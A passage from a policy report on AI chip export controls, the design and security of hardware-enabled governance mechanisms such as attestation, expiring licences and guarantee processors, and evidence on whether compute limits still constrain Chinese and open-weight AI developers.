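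| Effect on large Chinese customers | Provider identifies them and reports some training | Licence needed above 12 million TPP | BIS could require licences |
| Status in early December 2026 | Apparently never made final | In force | Passed by the House, not law |

The 2024 proposal would have given the government records of some customers that the November rule misses, though it would not have stopped a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia. Commerce could revive the identity checks while Congress considers the wider Remote Access Security Act. If the Senate does not pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

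## Security of controls built into hardware

Customer checks and export licences depend heavily on what people say about who is using a chip. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip or server that reports on, limits or conditions its use. It could supply evidence that doesn't depend on the owner's word. Sellers have to assure governments that the owner can't defeat such a mechanism, and assure owners that nobody can use it to spy on them or switch off their chips.

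Parts of the technology needed for these controls are already common. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) points out that iPhones use similar features to block unauthorised software, and that Google uses them to check chips in its data centres. But Apple and Google are mostly protecting against outsiders, whereas a control on AI chips would often have to work against the chip's owner, who has physical access to the hardware and plenty of time to attack it.

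### Attestation

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it runs. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an undated technical article on secure hardware, describes a process that works roughly like this:

1. During manufacture, the chip receives or generates a secret key. The maker records a matching public key, which can check the chip's signatures but can't produce them.
2. When the chip starts, a protected circuit called the root of trust examines the firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) and signs a report on it with the secret key.
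3. An attestation service, often run by the chip's maker, checks the firmware and compares the signature with its register of public keys. If both are in order, it issues a certificate.
4. A customer or regulator checks the certificate. The approved firmware can then vouch for other programs on the chip.

The secret key and the attestation service are both weak points. A supplier that kept a copy of the key could make an ordinary computer pass for a secure chip, and up to ten parties may handle a chip before it reaches the buyer. Flashbots therefore rejects keys that a manufacturer creates elsewhere and writes into the chip. It prefers a key that the chip makes from its own electrical noise, combined with one derived from tiny manufacturing differences. Neither key protects against an attestation service that issues false certificates.

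Nvidia's H100 can already attest to its firmware. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain how a developer could use this kind of feature to prove how it trained a model. The developer would give an auditor detailed logs of its software and data, and the chips' signatures would show that the logs matched what ran. But the developer could still run other software without attestation.

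In April 2025, Nvidia's system also did not work across multiple servers, which large training runs require, and Nvidia did not claim that it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) still describes the system as unable to cover several chips at once, but relies on a 2025 report, so that description may be out of date.

Researchers with physical access to current secure-computing hardware have broken its security guarantees. Regulators can therefore rely on attestation most safely when someone other than the suspected violator controls the machine, such as a cloud company renting chips to a customer. If the owner is the suspect, investigators should weigh a valid attestation alongside inspections and sales records, and should not close an investigation because of it alone.

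### Licences that run out

Unlike attestation, which reports what a chip is doing, a renewable licence can stop the chip from running. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, described a version called offline licensing. A chip would generate a new random number, and a regulator would sign a licence containing that number and a limit on use. The chip would check the signature, run until it reached the limit, and then need a new licence. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence.

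According to Ansari, a chip in RAND's version would fall to 1% of its normal performance once its licence expired. Intel already sells a product that unlocks chip features by licence, but its customers have less to gain from cheating than smugglers do.

An allowance measured in operations requires a usage meter. An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so a licence for 10²¹ operations would last about 29 days. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and link traffic, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter because firmware can access them. Measuring the compute used for a single model is even harder, because thousands of chips would have to combine their counts without including any work twice.

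Designers disagree about where to put the licence check. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes a firmware update, which could reach existing chips within a year if those chips have certain common security features. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks through each new chip. Each block would control a piece of essential circuitry, so an owner could not unlock the chip by disabling only one.

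The blocks would take up little room. Ten thousand of them, at 40,000 transistors each, would use 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari thinks 40,000 is too few once designers add protection against leaks and deliberate faults, but even blocks four times that size would use only 2%. Reliability is the harder problem, because a flaw in the blocks could stop an honest customer's chip from working.

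### Limits on links between chips

RAND's other 2024 design, the "fixed set", would let a chip exchange data at full speed only with an approved group of chips. The owner could run large models within the group but would have trouble joining many groups into a training cluster. One proposal would limit links outside the group to less than 1 gigabyte a second, compared with 900 for the H100's normal links.

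Low-bandwidth training methods weaken this control, as they weaken a rule requiring slow cables. Developers trained INTELLECT-1 with data exchanges only every 38 minutes. A model with 10 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes, which a link carrying 1 gigabyte per second can send in 20 seconds, or about 1% of that interval. A model with a trillion parameters would take 33 minutes, nearly the whole interval, though developers could shorten this by compressing the data or using many links at once. The limit might still hamper training of the largest models, but nobody has published a bandwidth figure that would reliably block it without affecting ordinary scientific computing.

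### A sealed guarantee processor

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing an AI chip in an enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to and from the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which would work as follows:

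1. It records relevant facts about the chip's work, such as the number of operations.
2. It exchanges signed records with the guarantee processors on other chips, so that together they can describe a large training run.
3. It signs a summary, for example that training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations, without revealing the exact number or the model's design.
4. If its owners or governments have given it rules, it blocks work that would break them.

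Sensors in the enclosure would detect tampering and erase the secret keys. They could also disable the AI chip permanently by blowing tiny fuses. The guarantee processor might require a firmware update every three months, so owners could not keep using a version with known flaws.

The guarantee processor would need to recheck only part of the AI chip's work. A Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, so a processor with about 1/192 of its power could recheck one unit at a time. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting the guarantee logic in a server's network card, which already handles traffic between machines and which a company other than Nvidia can supply. This could be quicker than redesigning the AI chip, but a part added later is easier to separate from the chip it monitors.

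Secure enclosures exist for smaller devices. In 2025 four products, from IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Designers would have to adapt such enclosures to AI chips, which give off a lot of heat. It is unclear whether the enclosures would stop a government laboratory from breaking in.

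Even a perfect guarantee processor couldn't detect a user's intentions. If someone uses a model to look for weaknesses in a computer system, the calculations may be the same whether the user wants to repair the system or attack it.

### How ready the designs are

In April 2026, Ansari reviewed 20 ways of governing AI hardware and sorted them into four grades. Some appear in more than one grade because their simple versions are ready before their secure ones.

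| Grade | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Production systems or functional prototypes exist | Cloud usage records; identifying training on cooperative clouds; rough power monitoring; trade-data analysis; inspections; suspending cloud accounts; export controls; reporting large training runs |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer checks; chip registers; software location checks; attestation with commercial hardware; identifying training despite evasion; limits on cluster networks outside the chip; wider controls on production |
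| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip metering; attestation that resists state attackers; secure attestation of AI workloads; cryptographic proof of training; FlexHEG; off-switches; remote disablement; hardware-enforced licences |
| Speculative | Concept only | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval; link limits built into chips; remote disablement that other states would accept |

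None of the currently deployable mechanisms requires a new chip feature. Nearly all the controls that could enforce a limit inside a hostile owner's building are in the bottom two grades. Ansari based the grades on published work, without a formal survey of engineers, so companies or intelligence agencies may be further along in secret. Governments have also already adopted some of the listed mechanisms. BIS, for example, requires some customer checks.

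In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading companies could harden chips sufficiently in 18 months to four years. It recommended starting with licences in firmware, then making chips tamper-evident, so that tampering leaves lasting traces, and working towards chips that owners could not tamper with. Nvidia's location software is one advance since then, but according to Ansari, as of April 2026 nobody had built working chips with FlexHEG or embedded off-switches and tested them against physical attack.

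The incentives have changed too. In October 2023, BIS asked for ideas for hardware that could limit the training of dangerous models, and said it might exempt chips with such hardware from export controls. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) urged the government to offer companies such rewards for developing better security. Congress has since moved towards requirements. A requirement applies even to companies that would ignore a reward, but it also gives companies a reason to do the cheapest thing that satisfies the law.

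Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG in large data centres by 2027, which now looks very unlikely for versions built into the chip. They estimated that such a version would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in leading AI development, from when a manufacturer began serious work. If that work began in December 2026, the new chips would displace older ones sometime between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that older chips would meanwhile keep running with few or no guarantees. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore recommend developing offline licensing and fixed sets in parallel.

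### Three kinds of adversary

How secure a control must be depends on who wants to defeat it. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of adversary:

| Adversary | What it can realistically do | Suggested standard |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial company | Mostly exploit software flaws or disguise its work | Cheating costs more than complying |
| Well-resourced non-state group | Attack selected chips physically with equipment on sale | Cheating costs more than complying |
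| Nation state | Use specialised laboratories, or corrupt the supply chain | Cheating leaves evidence that others can find |

The 2024 *flex HEGs memo*, which set out the original idea, required that there be "no technically viable means to bypass" the check, even for highly skilled attackers. Ansari argues against this standard. A state laboratory can probably bypass the check on a few chips, but doing so by hand on thousands would be far too slow and expensive. Inspectors who find traces of tampering can report it, as nuclear inspectors do, so the hardware does not have to be unbreakable.

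This argument is persuasive for a treaty whose members admit inspectors and want to look compliant. It is much less persuasive for smuggled chips, because American officials may never see even perfect evidence of tampering with a Blackwell server in an unknown building in China. The standard also doesn't restrain a government that openly leaves an agreement, since its chips would keep working after the inspectors left. Petrie and Aarne would use tamper-evident hardware to counter covert cheating and self-disabling hardware to counter open defiance.

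Tampering with the supply chain is a greater danger than attacks on single chips, because one change at the design stage or the factory could affect every chip in a production run. *The Die is Cast*, Levine's 2020 article on hardware security, describes how US government investigators set up a fictitious company in 2011 and asked for parts with made-up part numbers. They received 40 offers from sellers in China, and several of the sellers sent bogus parts. That test concerned counterfeits, which are easier to spot than a hidden change to a genuine design.

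### When the control becomes the danger

A control that can disable a chip is also valuable to an attacker. Someone who stole a regulator's licensing key might issue licences to smugglers, and someone who gained control of firmware updates could shut down hospitals' or banks' servers. The legitimate authority could also abuse its power, a worry China's regulator has raised about the H20.

Publishing the design would help buyers look for hidden functions. Petrie and Aarne suggest an open-source guarantee processor, with physical scans of randomly chosen chips to confirm that the factory followed the design. But a thorough scan destroys the chip, and Levine found no certain way to tell whether a chip had been altered. Smaller circuits make alterations harder to detect, although they also make it harder for an attacker to read the chip's secrets.

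Another precaution is to use three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority, so that two could override a third with a hidden fault. But this would give more suppliers access to the system, and one bad part might be enough to sabotage a chip.

Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. They would also let several governments share control of the rules. Suppose any three of five governments could approve an update. A thief would then need three signing keys, and no government could change the rules alone. If all five had to approve, one government could block an update and, if chips needed a new update every three months, stop every chip. An agreement should therefore say what chips do when no update is approved. Letting them continue under the old rules would prevent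 blackmail but could leave a known flaw in place.

The simplest way to prevent abuse is to design the controls without the ability to disable chips. A processor that only verified claims would still give a government evidence. It would suit buyers who fear sudden disconnection, but it could not stop smugglers who don't care about being caught.

### Turning security research into a rule

Rule-makers should first identify the likely attacker, because how secure a control is depends on who is trying to defeat it. CNAS wanted the Commerce Department to study the likely attackers in each export market, and it distinguished between chip owners who are barely adversarial, those who cheat covertly and those who cheat openly. A chip owned by a Malaysian bank could need very different protection from the same chip owned by a smuggler's front company.

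For commercial smugglers, the rule-maker can compare the cost of defeating a control with the reward. Suppose defeating it costs $1 million once and another $500 a chip, and a diverted chip earns $10,000 more than a legal sale:

chips needed to break even = one-off cost ÷ (extra income − cost per chip) = 1,000,000 ÷ (10,000 − 500) ≈ 105

Defeating the control becomes profitable after about 105 chips, or 13 eight-chip servers. The table shows what would change this result. The last two rows assume that a detected smuggler loses $40,000 per chip in fines and confiscated hardware.

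| Situation | One-off cost | Expected cost per chip | Chips needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $1 million | $500 | 105 |
| Much harder to defeat the first time | $100 million | $500 | 10,500 |
| Each chip needs a separate attack | $1 million | $12,000 | Never pays |
| 10% chance of detection | $1 million | $4,500 | 182 |
| 25% chance of detection | $1 million | $10,500 | Never pays |

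Raising the cost per chip deters both small dealers and someone planning to divert 50,000 chips, while raising the one-off cost deters only the dealers. A rule should therefore require a unique secret key for each device, so that a key taken from one chip is useless on another. A regulator can then also cancel a stolen key without affecting honest owners. Petrie and Aarne warn that unique keys are not enough if they all unlock the same firmware, because an attacker would need to obtain that firmware only once. Governments may pay far more than $10,000 for a chip, so this calculation can't show that a control would stop a state.

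The rule should then state the required property in terms that a laboratory can test. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, quotes wording that stops officials from reading the bill to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch. Almost any added software uses some processing power, so a company could object to nearly every mechanism on these grounds. A testable version might read:

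> A required mechanism must not slow a chip that has not been tampered with by more than 1% on a published set of training and inference tests. It must not let any outside message, or the absence of one, stop or slow the chip.

An independent laboratory could measure the speed of 150 chips chosen at random from production. Measurements cannot prove that a chip has no hidden command, so the laboratory would also have to review the design and pay specialists to try to break it. The 1% limit is only an example, but a company can design chips to meet it and a court can decide whether they do. This clause would also rule out renewable licences, so a legislature that wanted them would have to say so openly and drop the second sentence.

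The tests should give whole products to people acting as the named adversary. FIPS 140 offers a model for certification, though AI chips have no established standard for tamper protection. CNAS proposed teams of friendly attackers and public prizes for finding flaws. Flashbots adds that a prize that rises over time gives an estimate of an attack's cost. If nobody claims a $1 million prize for defeating a control, the figure in the example above may be too low, although a smuggler with a working attack might keep it secret.

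The deadline for adding a control should depend on whether it needs new firmware or new circuits. A year may be enough for firmware on chips that have suitable security features. A requirement for new circuits should apply only to chips whose design begins after officials publish the standard, because adding circuits to all the leading chips could take one to four years. Ansari advises governments to fund research on mechanisms that aren't ready before making them compulsory. Companies may have little reason to finish that research unless they expect a requirement or a reward, so a law could set a provisional date that becomes binding only once a product has passed independent tests.

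Regulators should also decide in advance what to do when a control fails. A chipmaker could have 30 days to issue a firmware update for a serious flaw, and inspectors could check affected chips until owners installed it. Regulators could cancel individual keys after an attack, but owners would need a way to appeal and a replacement key if the cancellation was a mistake. Software updates can't fix every failure. Levine notes that only replacing a device can remove malicious hardware, and chips with a fixed encryption method may need replacing if someone breaks it. In those cases, officials would have to withdraw the security certificate and treat the chips as having no control.

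## Whether hardware still limits AI capability

Even a perfect export control or location check would limit only hardware. All the policies described so far are based on the assumption that developers with fewer chips will build less capable AI, which the evidence only partly supports. The best models have needed more and more compute, but Chinese developers with roughly a tenth as much as the leading American companies are usually only months behind.

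### How much compute the leaders use

The compute used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which amounts to more than a thousandfold every five years. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs and that experts expect the number to grow, possibly to millions, by 2030. Better algorithms and data also explain some of the progress over this period, but companies would hardly buy so many chips if they could get the same results with a few.

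Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, such as testing whether a new method still works in a larger model, rather than for final training runs. A developer short of chips can therefore test fewer ideas.

Serving users also takes a lot of compute. DeepSeek's R1 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so it needs about 74 billion operations to produce one. Training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to produce 54 trillion tokens. If ten million people each used 20,000 tokens a day, serving them for about nine months would take as many operations as training the model did. If a million people each used a million tokens a day by running AI agents, serving them would take that many operations in 54 days.

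The United States has most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 had ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. Other counts give China anything from 5% to 15%, because they measure different things:

- The 15% is China's share of the performance of the large clusters in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Federal Reserve (2026) staff, who use Epoch AI's data on clusters, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is so opaque.
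- The figure of just over 5% is Epoch AI's estimate of what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. It leaves out the capacity they rent abroad.

The difference is also large at single sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The Huawei site has 170 megawatts of power for its computers, about twice what a site full of H100s would need for the same amount of computing.

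Chinese developers have complained openly about a shortage of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, and Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, described compute as a tight constraint. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening", but the remark, as Epoch AI quotes it, doesn't mention chips. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that Chinese technology leaders were lowering expectations because of the gap in compute. Their companies also ordered more than two million H200s and rent Nvidia chips abroad, which they would have little reason to do if better engineering had made hardware unimportant.

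### How far behind the followers are

Much of the evidence on the other side comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the best are Chinese. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, which users can access only through the developer. It compared them on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

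For each day from January to May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. This method favours open-weight models, because a model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of statistical resamples. If it had to have the higher score, the average gap would be six months. The true gap may be larger still, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which developers cannot practise on, and companies with closed models do not always release their best ones.

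The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured the gap in hacking skills between open-weight and closed models. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten attempts to break into simulated corporate networks. The main network would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into.

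| Test | Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, since 2023 | Best Chinese and best US | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI's general index, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI's cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and best closed | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and earlier closed models | 4 months |
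| AISI's short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro and earlier closed models | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | GLM-5.2 and earlier closed models | Just under 7 months |

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the main simulated network than a closed model released seven months earlier, so it trailed closed models there by more than seven months. Still, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the open-weight models seem to have narrowed the gap.

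AISI's result doesn't show that open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but still well behind the strongest closed American models. The two findings are compatible because a model can be only a few months behind the leaders and still be much weaker if they have just made a large advance.

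Developers' own comparisons are less reliable. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, but Moonshot chose which benchmarks to publish.

### How they keep up with fewer chips

Chatham House argues that AI has outgrown controls centred on hardware, because developers can improve models through better algorithms and design. Its example is DeepSeek, which relied on better memory management and synthetic data (training text produced by AI models). DeepSeek does illustrate efficiency, but it trained V3 on Nvidia chips, so it doesn't show what a developer could do without them. Chatham House still wants compute thresholds and checks on cloud customers.

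Better algorithms don't by themselves favour the developer with fewer chips. If two developers both learn to train the same model with a third of the compute, the one with ten times as much hardware keeps its tenfold advantage. Epoch AI adds that some inventions save more compute in larger training runs, and that the richest companies can test more ideas and pay researchers more.

Training on the outputs of another company's model is different because it mostly helps companies that are behind. A developer asks a leading model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, a practice usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, although about 4 billion can be enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 to a smaller model.

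The smaller model doesn't learn everything. R1 answered 71.5% of the questions correctly on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A model with 32 billion parameters that learned from R1 scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. Companies can make distillation harder by keeping their best models to themselves. Somebody with more hardware also has to train the leading model first.

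Developers can also spread training over several sites. Barnett warns that this could let someone train a dangerous model on clusters that are each too small to monitor. For example, the MIRI draft treaty would not require an owner to register any of 63 clusters of 16 H100s, which together contain 1,008 chips. In the ideal case, they would reach the draft's training limit in about 12 days, though slow connections would lengthen this. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the size at which monitoring starts. The developer would still need all 1,008 chips, so distributed training weakens rules about single sites much more than rules about a country's total supply.

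### Why the gaps do not measure the controls

Neither the existence of a gap nor its length of a few months shows whether export controls have worked. Chinese developers trained some of these models under controls that leaked badly. They obtained smuggled chips and rented others abroad, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes the rented chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) calculates that the dies Huawei obtained from TSMC were equivalent to about a million H100s. The gaps are therefore weak evidence of what tight controls would do.

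Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without US restrictions. Comparing open-weight models with closed ones is also different from comparing Chinese models with American ones, because OpenAI has released open-weight models and Alibaba keeps some of its own closed.

A short gap is compatible with compute mattering a great deal, because the leaders' position a few months ago already required far less effort than their position today. Suppose capability depends only on training compute multiplied by efficiency, and both grow at the same rate for everyone:

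months behind = 12 × log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly growth in compute × yearly gain in efficiency)

If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and efficiency threefold, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is 11 months behind. If distillation cuts the disadvantage from tenfold to threefold, the gap is about five months, close to what Epoch AI and AISI found. Halving the follower's compute adds a little over three months. This model is crude, and faster efficiency gains would shorten all these times, but it suggests that gaps should be a matter of months even if compute is decisive.

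### How fast the compute for a given capability falls

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The range is wide partly because researchers measure different things. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated a factor of about 3 by comparing how well language models of different years and sizes predicted text. Comparing models on a broad set of benchmarks gives about 6. Aaron Scher of MIRI reached estimates of 16 to 60 by tracking the least compute anyone has used to match a score that others had already reached.

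Estimates of how fast training efficiency improves depend heavily on which models are compared, as two pairs in Epoch AI's data show. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after the original GPT-4, scored higher with about a sixth of the training compute, which implies that efficiency improved by at least 2.9 times a year. DeepSeek's R1 update of May 2025 matched Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about an eighth of the compute, only three months after Claude's release. That would be a yearly improvement of several thousand times, far faster than training methods improve. DeepSeek probably used compute more efficiently to begin with, and may have learned from other companies' models. High estimates of catch-up progress include some of these effects, so they give a fair idea of how soon others might match an old model but a poor one of how fast the leaders' own methods improve.

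At a steady rate, the time for the requirement to fall tenfold is:

years = 1 ÷ log₁₀(yearly efficiency gain)

| Yearly gain | Time for a tenfold fall | Time for 10,000 chips' work to need only 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.1 years |

Inspectors could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, but not one with a hundred. A treaty that relied on finding large sites would therefore work for one to four years before developers could train today's leading models undetected, unless it also slowed research on efficiency. Nobody knows whether efficiency will keep improving at these rates.

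### Keeping a lead, denying a capability, limiting the actors

Hardware controls are best suited to keeping a lead, because a lead depends on how much more compute one side has, and efficiency gains that both sides share don't change that ratio. The Council on Foreign Relations, which opposes selling H200 chips to China, calculates that exporting three million of them in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could make itself until at least 2028. Epoch AI thinks the gap in capability is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. The gap could widen if AI systems begin to do much of the research, because a company with more chips can run more of those systems.

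But the lead may last only months, and chip controls don't stop distillation. A government that wants a longer lead would also have to persuade companies to watch for customers who collect outputs in bulk, or to release their best models later.

Controls are much less effective at denying a fixed capability, such as the ability to break into a certain kind of computer system. They can delay it, but the capability needs less compute each year. Once someone publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and even the largest open models fit on an ordinary hard drive, at about a terabyte. Running the model is cheap too. AISI estimated that a long attempt on one of its simulated networks cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with the closed models.

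Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an example from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. No chip control now in force could remove that ability. Open models' lag of four to seven months behind closed ones can still be valuable if defenders use the better closed models to repair their systems in that time, which is how AISI thinks of the gap.

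Limiting the number of actors through hardware works at the frontier but not below it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading system of 2030 will contain two million chips and cost $200 billion, which very few companies or governments could afford. Ownership is already concentrated. According to Epoch AI, five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A regulator could monitor five companies closely.

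Owners of AI chips rent them out, so there can be many more developers than owners. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, which leaves a lot of hardware that a newcomer could rent. Matching last year's best model also gets cheaper, even though the cost of training the best model rises every year. A policy that aims to limit the most advanced work to a few organisations could therefore succeed for years while hundreds became able to train a model as good as GPT-4.
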